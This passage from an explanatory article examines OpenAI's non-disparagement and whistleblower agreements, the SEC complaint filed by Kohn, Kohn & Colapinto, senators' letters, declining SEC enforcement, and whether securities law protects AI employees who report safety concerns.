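OpenAI answered on 31 July, when Jason Kwon promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, NDTV reported. A day later, Altman wrote on X that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with its right to cancel vested equity. He mentioned neither the exception for mutual agreements nor tender offers. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had voided the terms for "all current and former employees", according to a Washington Post report carried by the Portland Press Herald. Given these differing statements, a former employee with a mutual clause could reasonably have been unsure whether it still applied.

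Grassley wrote separately on 1 August. His staff had already asked OpenAI twice for records, and his spokesperson said that the company had not yet provided them. Grassley (2024) put three questions to Altman, with a deadline of 15 August:

- Had OpenAI removed the restrictive terms from its agreements, and if so, could he see the new versions?
- How many times since 2023 had employees asked the company for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it agreed?
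- How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had they ended?

The second question was a way to test the allegation about prior consent. Any requests would suggest that employees believed they needed permission. Zero requests would be harder to interpret, since that could mean either that nobody took the requirement seriously or that nobody dared to ask. The third question concerned information that the SEC would not disclose. There is no public record of OpenAI's answer to either question.

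On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, addressed OpenAI's claim that its policies already protected whistleblowers. According to their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2024), Kwon had told the five senators that the employee handbook now let staff report to any government agency. Warren and Trahan asked whether the handbook or an employee's contract would prevail if the two conflicted. A handbook that allowed reporting would not necessarily make up for a contract that illegally restricted it. The SEC had charged Guggenheim because its compliance manual did not allow reporting, even though its code of conduct did.

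They also asked how many reports OpenAI's anonymous hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether anyone who used it had faced discipline.

### What the complaint changed at OpenAI

According to a CV from KKC's side of the case, the complaint led OpenAI to release employees from their NDAs. This cannot be right, because OpenAI sent its release before KKC filed the complaint, and the release covered non-disparagement clauses rather than NDAs.

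The complaint is more likely to have prompted three later changes. The first came in July 2024, when OpenAI sent employees a follow-up message and updated its documents, as Kwon told the senators. The May release had dealt with criticism and equity but not with prior consent or whistleblower awards, so the complaint raised problems that OpenAI had yet to fix. But the complaint was confidential, and unless the SEC or someone else told OpenAI about it earlier, the company would have learned of it from the press on 13 July. It is unclear whether the update came before or after that date. The contents of the new documents are also unclear, so Warren and Trahan asked for copies.

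The second candidate is the whistleblower policy that OpenAI published in October 2024. Its statement that staff may report to government agencies addresses the complaint's central charge quite directly. KKC's letter had led to the Washington Post story, and both Grassley and Warren cited the letter when they demanded answers, so the complaint probably added to the pressure to publish. The Right to Warn signatories had also applied pressure in June by asking for better reporting channels. OpenAI was already citing a whistleblower policy on the day the story broke, so the complaint may have influenced the decision to publish the policy more than the decision to write it.

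OpenAI revised the policy again in January 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) named four agencies to which employees may report, including the SEC and the California Attorney General's Office. The inclusion of the Attorney General's Office suggests that this revision had a different cause, California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January and protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general.

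The announcement does not mention awards, so it is unclear whether employees may accept them. Brink's had to tell its employees explicitly that they could. OpenAI also stressed that employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except where the law protects the disclosure. An employee may therefore take confidential test results to the SEC as evidence of fraud, but would not have the same protection for giving them to a journalist.

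### No public action by the SEC

As of December 2026, there is no public record of the SEC charging OpenAI over its contracts or confirming that it opened an investigation. Kohn told The Washington Post in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not establish whether the agency was investigating. An SEC spokesperson would not confirm that a complaint existed, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024).

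The SEC was still enforcing the rule vigorously at the time. Its September 2024 settlements came just over two months after Kohn's letter, but OpenAI was not among the companies that settled. The company is also not on the SEC's list of cases under the rule, which was last updated in April 2025.

Enforcement then slowed under Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins. Hodgkins, Abecassis and Haller (2026) found in *SEC's Enforcement Slowdown May Raise Oversight Questions* that the SEC brought 67 cases of all kinds between October 2025 and March 2026, compared with 201 in the same months a year earlier. The agency's first Rule 21F-17(a) case under Atkins, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, did not come until May 2026.

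That case suggests that the SEC could still fine OpenAI. About 148 departing Foot Locker employees had signed agreements waiving whistleblower awards. The company had removed the waiver by June 2024, before the SEC contacted it, and was no longer publicly traded by the time of the order. The SEC still fined it $148,000, or about $1,000 per agreement, nearly two years after it had removed the waiver. At that rate, OpenAI would pay about half a million dollars for the 500 or so exit agreements its former employees may have signed.

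The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still act on contracts that OpenAI was using in 2024. Outsiders may learn more if OpenAI goes public, because its public prospectus must describe any significant legal proceedings, including those the company knows a government agency is planning. OpenAI confidentially submitted plans for a share offering to the SEC in June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*.

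## How commentators judged securities law as a route for AI safety concerns

When the whistleblowers' letter became public in July 2024, commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI had made a routine drafting mistake or tried to frighten its staff. The Bloomberg finance columnist Matt Levine retold his old joke about easy money in *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs* (2024). In the joke, a new hedge fund employee signs an agreement not to disclose the fund's secrets "unless required by law" and sends the agreement to the SEC, which fines the fund $10 million and gives the employee $3 million.

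The joke works because the SEC reads NDAs strictly. An exception for disclosures "required by law" does not cover a voluntary tip, because no law requires whistleblowers to come forward. The sums are realistic for a hedge fund. Legal Dive reported that the SEC fined D.E. Shaw $10 million in 2023 because its agreements barred staff from giving confidential information to third parties, with no exception for SEC whistleblowers.

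OpenAI's NDAs might earn a whistleblower less. According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over agreements with 22 former employees, or about $10,000 per agreement. At that rate, OpenAI's roughly 500 exit agreements would cost it about $5 million. The estimate based on Foot Locker's fine was a tenth of that, too little to earn a whistleblower an award. These estimates are rough because the SEC doesn't set fines by multiplying a fixed amount per agreement.

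### The disputed threat of prosecution

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, took the news much more seriously. He wrote on LessWrong that it looked worse than the non-disparagement scandal, and that OpenAI had crossed a new line if it had threatened staff with prosecution for going to the authorities. He later added that the claim about prosecution was probably exaggerated, but he still thought the waiver of whistleblower awards was bad enough on its own.

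He changed his mind because other commenters could not find the threat in the letter. The claim came from Kohn's remark to The Washington Post about trade secret law, and it was not among the four violations KKC listed in its press release. Breaking a contract is normally a civil matter, so commenters wondered how it could lead to prosecution.

There are two plausible explanations. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that people who wrongfully disclose trade secrets can face criminal charges. If OpenAI's agreements mentioned those penalties but not the immunity for confidential reports to the government, Kohn could fairly have called that a threat. Alternatively, the newspaper may have misunderstood him. Kohn also said that the agreements "potentially violate federal obstruction of justice laws", but that would be a crime by OpenAI, not its staff. The agreements that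 KKC gave the SEC would probably settle the question, but they are still confidential.

OpenAI may simply have used a typical Silicon Valley NDA without consulting a lawyer who knew the SEC's rules. That possibility matters more for judging OpenAI's motives than for the SEC case, because the company could have broken Rule 21F-17(a) without bad intent.

### Kohn's case for the SEC

Kohn argues for using securities law mostly on practical grounds, since employees can use it without waiting for Congress to act. The United States has no agency that enforces AI safety rules in general, but the SEC already has investigators, the power to impose penalties, and a rule that applies directly to the contracts.

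The SEC also lets people report anonymously and pays them if their information leads to a large enough penalty. According to Schepis (2025), its whistleblower programme was the first to offer both. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* explains that a lawyer files the report and deals with the agency, so the employee's name need not appear. To collect an award, the employee must eventually tell the SEC who they are, but it does not publish identifying information.

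Some evidence suggests that these features matter. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and only 13 percent had reported anonymously. Money motivated 27 percent, while at least 87 percent seemed to have moral reasons. But few of these people could have received an award, so the study provides little evidence of how many more people would come forward if awards were available. It also probably understates anonymous reporting, because whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

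Kohn's firm represents whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in recommending this route. In places its guide makes the route sound wider than it is. The firm writes that AI employees may be able to use the SEC programme to report "underlying safety concerns" that might interest any federal agency, although the SEC enforces only securities law.

### Private companies and retaliation

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, hoped that the SEC would investigate OpenAI but thought existing law was inadequate. It argued that Congress designed the Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley protections for employees of public companies, and that these protections "cannot be extended to employees of private AI companies". It also objected that even an employee of a public company has to link a safety concern to a securities violation.

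The first objection is too sweeping because the ban on silencing people is separate from the ban on punishing them. Rule 21F-17(a), which bans silencing, applies to any "person", including a private company. When the SEC fined Monolith, a regional director of the agency said that "both private and public companies" had to comply (SEC, 2023). Monolith's agreements included a disclaimer beginning "nothing in this agreement is intended to limit", but the SEC fined it because employees still had to give up their whistleblower awards.

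The SEC can also investigate private companies for misleading their investors, and it had reportedly begun investigating OpenAI before KKC filed its complaint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The SEC sent the company a subpoena the next month, according to OODA Loop. By February 2024 the agency was examining Altman's internal communications to find out whether investors had been misled (Shetti, 2024, *US SEC investigating if OpenAI investors were misled, WSJ reports*). There is no public record of charges from that investigation.

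The Center for AI Policy is more accurate on retaliation, though employees of private companies do have some protection. Dodd-Frank forbids any "employer" to punish someone for reporting a securities violation to the SEC. But the Supreme Court limited this protection in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). A property company had fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. The Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not told the SEC.

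The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect people who report suspected fraud to a manager, but mainly at public companies. The result is a patchwork:

| What the employee faces | Private company | Public company |
|---|---|---|
| A contract that forbids contacting the SEC | Rule 21F-17(a) applies | Rule 21F-17(a) applies |
| Dismissal for reporting suspected securities fraud to the SEC | Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley |
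| Dismissal for reporting suspected securities fraud only to a manager | State law at best | Sarbanes-Oxley |
| Dismissal for reporting a lawful danger | State law at best | State law at best |

The gap for people who tell only a manager is serious because many whistleblowers start by reporting internally, as half of those Beri and Baker studied did. The SEC encourages this, since it may pay a larger award to someone who used the company's own reporting system, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). At a private company, an employee who reports internally has no Dodd-Frank protection until they also go to the SEC. State law partly fills the gap in California, where most leading AI companies are based, by protecting internal reports of lawbreaking.

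### A failed safety test

The Center for AI Policy's second objection is harder to answer. Suppose an AI company tests a new model and finds that it effectively helps with cyberattacks. The company had promised not to release such a model, but it releases this one anyway and announces that it passed the test. An employee on the testing team has the real results.

If the company repeated the false claim to investors while raising money, the employee could report suspected securities fraud, even at a private company. To win a typical fraud case, the SEC would have to show that:

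- the statement was false or misleading;
- it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have thought it important;
- the company made it in connection with the purchase or sale of securities;
- the company knew that it was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

The test results would prove that the statement was false. If executives had seen the results, that would help show the company knew it was false. The dispute would probably be over whether the statement was material. The company could say that investors cared about its revenue, not about one safety test. The SEC could reply that a dangerous model might lead to lawsuits or force the company to withdraw a product, either of which could cost investors a lot of money.

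The employee would not need to settle any of this before making a report, because Rule 21F-17(a) covers "possible" violations. The company could not use an NDA to keep the employee from the SEC, even if the legal question was uncertain. But the SEC has no power to recall an unsafe model. Even if it won, it could only punish the deception, by fining the company and seeking money for investors.

If the company had told its investors privately about the failed test and lied only to the public, the danger would be the same, but there would be little basis for a securities case because the investors would have known the truth. The employee would have to find another law and another agency. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered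 the public". The state is suing under state unfair-competition and nuisance law, which does not require it to show that any investor was deceived.

A company might also release the model without mentioning the test, which is generally not securities fraud unless the company had a duty to speak or the omission made something else it said misleading. An employee who wants to warn the government before anything goes wrong may therefore have no false statement to report. Sayidali and colleagues concluded that if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and told the government, it was unclear whether any existing law would have protected that person.

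### The complaint against Google

At least one later whistleblower has used securities law against an AI developer in this way. In August 2025 a former Google employee filed a complaint with the SEC, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). The complaint concerned a support request that Google's cloud division received in July 2024 from an Israeli military email address. The sender wanted help making the Gemini model better at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Google staff made suggestions and ran tests.

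At the time, Google's published AI principles ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. A company does not normally violate securities law by breaking its own ethical principles. But Google had also included the principles in federal filings, so the whistleblower argued that the company had misled investors.

Google denied breaking its principles. It said the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any "meaningful" use. This may be a weak ethical defence, since a small account can still help an army find targets, but it is a stronger defence against securities fraud, because investors in a company of Google's size would hardly notice such a sum. The whistleblower could reply that investors cared whether Google kept its promises, not how much this customer paid. The SEC declined to comment,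 and there is no public record of it acting on the complaint.

Google had already dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. The change could not excuse earlier false statements, but it made similar complaints about later work much harder to bring. Some companies may make fewer safety promises if they can be sued for breaking them but not for declining to make them.

### Enforcement and awards since 2024

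Kohn's route depends on the SEC's willingness to use its powers, and the agency has become less active since he filed the complaint. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, found that the SEC had "de-emphasized" cases under Rule 21F-17. The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 to pursue fraud involving AI and other new technologies, but by March 2026 the agency had brought only one AI-related fraud case under Atkins.

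SEC enforcement continued to slow. The agency brought a total of 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 (SEC, 2026), 22 percent fewer than the year before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. The SEC stressed that the number of cases is an incomplete measure of its work, which is fair, since one large fraud case can matter more than dozens of small ones. But an agency concentrating on serious fraud might well put aside a complaint about contract wording.

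The SEC also has fewer people to read complaints. Its headcount fell by 17 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden (2026), a law firm that represents employees. That year the agency received about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people.

The total awarded fell even more steeply, then partly recovered. Whistleblower Network News put it at $600 million in fiscal 2023, $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. In 2026 it rose to more than $158 million across 65 awards, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

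The programme is less erratic than these totals make it look. The SEC made 47 awards in 2024 and 48 in 2025, so the total fell between those years because the awards were smaller. A single whistleblower received more than $50 million in April 2026, about a third of that year's total. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) reported that the company in that case had misled investors about the success of one of its units. An AI company that exaggerated its safety record to investors could in principle face a similar case.

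Smoak thought the agency had become stingier with awards but still strongly supported the programme. The recovery may not last, because fewer cases in 2026 will probably mean fewer awards in later years. Even so, the SEC offers large rewards, which lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out are missing from the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Debevoise warned companies that the time limit for bringing fraud cases would outlast the Trump administration, so a future SEC could still act on what employees report now. That is little help to someone who has just lost their job. They may do better to sue under state employment law, as a former xAI engineer did in California in June 2026. He claims the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

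### What a stock market listing changes

The SEC has become less active, but stock market listings are making securities law more useful to AI employees. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and OpenAI has filed confidentially to do the same. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud to a manager. An Anthropic researcher who believes the company has misled shareholders about a safety test can now report this to a manager and have federal protection without going to the SEC first.

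A public company also has to tell investors much more. It publishes a prospectus before the listing and regular reports afterwards, including descriptions of the main risks to its business. An employee can compare these documents with what they see at work. The link to investors is also easier to show, because people trade the company's shares every day based on what it says.

Some commentators wanted the SEC to use OpenAI's listing to get more information about who controls safety there. A commentary in Fortune (2026) urged the agency to pause the listing or attach conditions to it. OpenAI's non-profit foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions", but the company's articles of incorporation don't define the phrase. If OpenAI had to explain it in a prospectus, an employee who saw executives overrule the foundation would have a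 specific statement to challenge.

But a listing doesn't remove the need to show that investors were misled, and a company can protect itself by disclosing the dangers. Kohn quoted OpenAI's own acknowledgement that the risks of AI could be "existential" to show how serious they are. That acknowledgement would also help OpenAI against any shareholder who claimed not to have known that its technology might be dangerous. An employee would have a much stronger case with evidence of a false statement about a particular test than with evidence that the company was taking a risk it had already disclosed.
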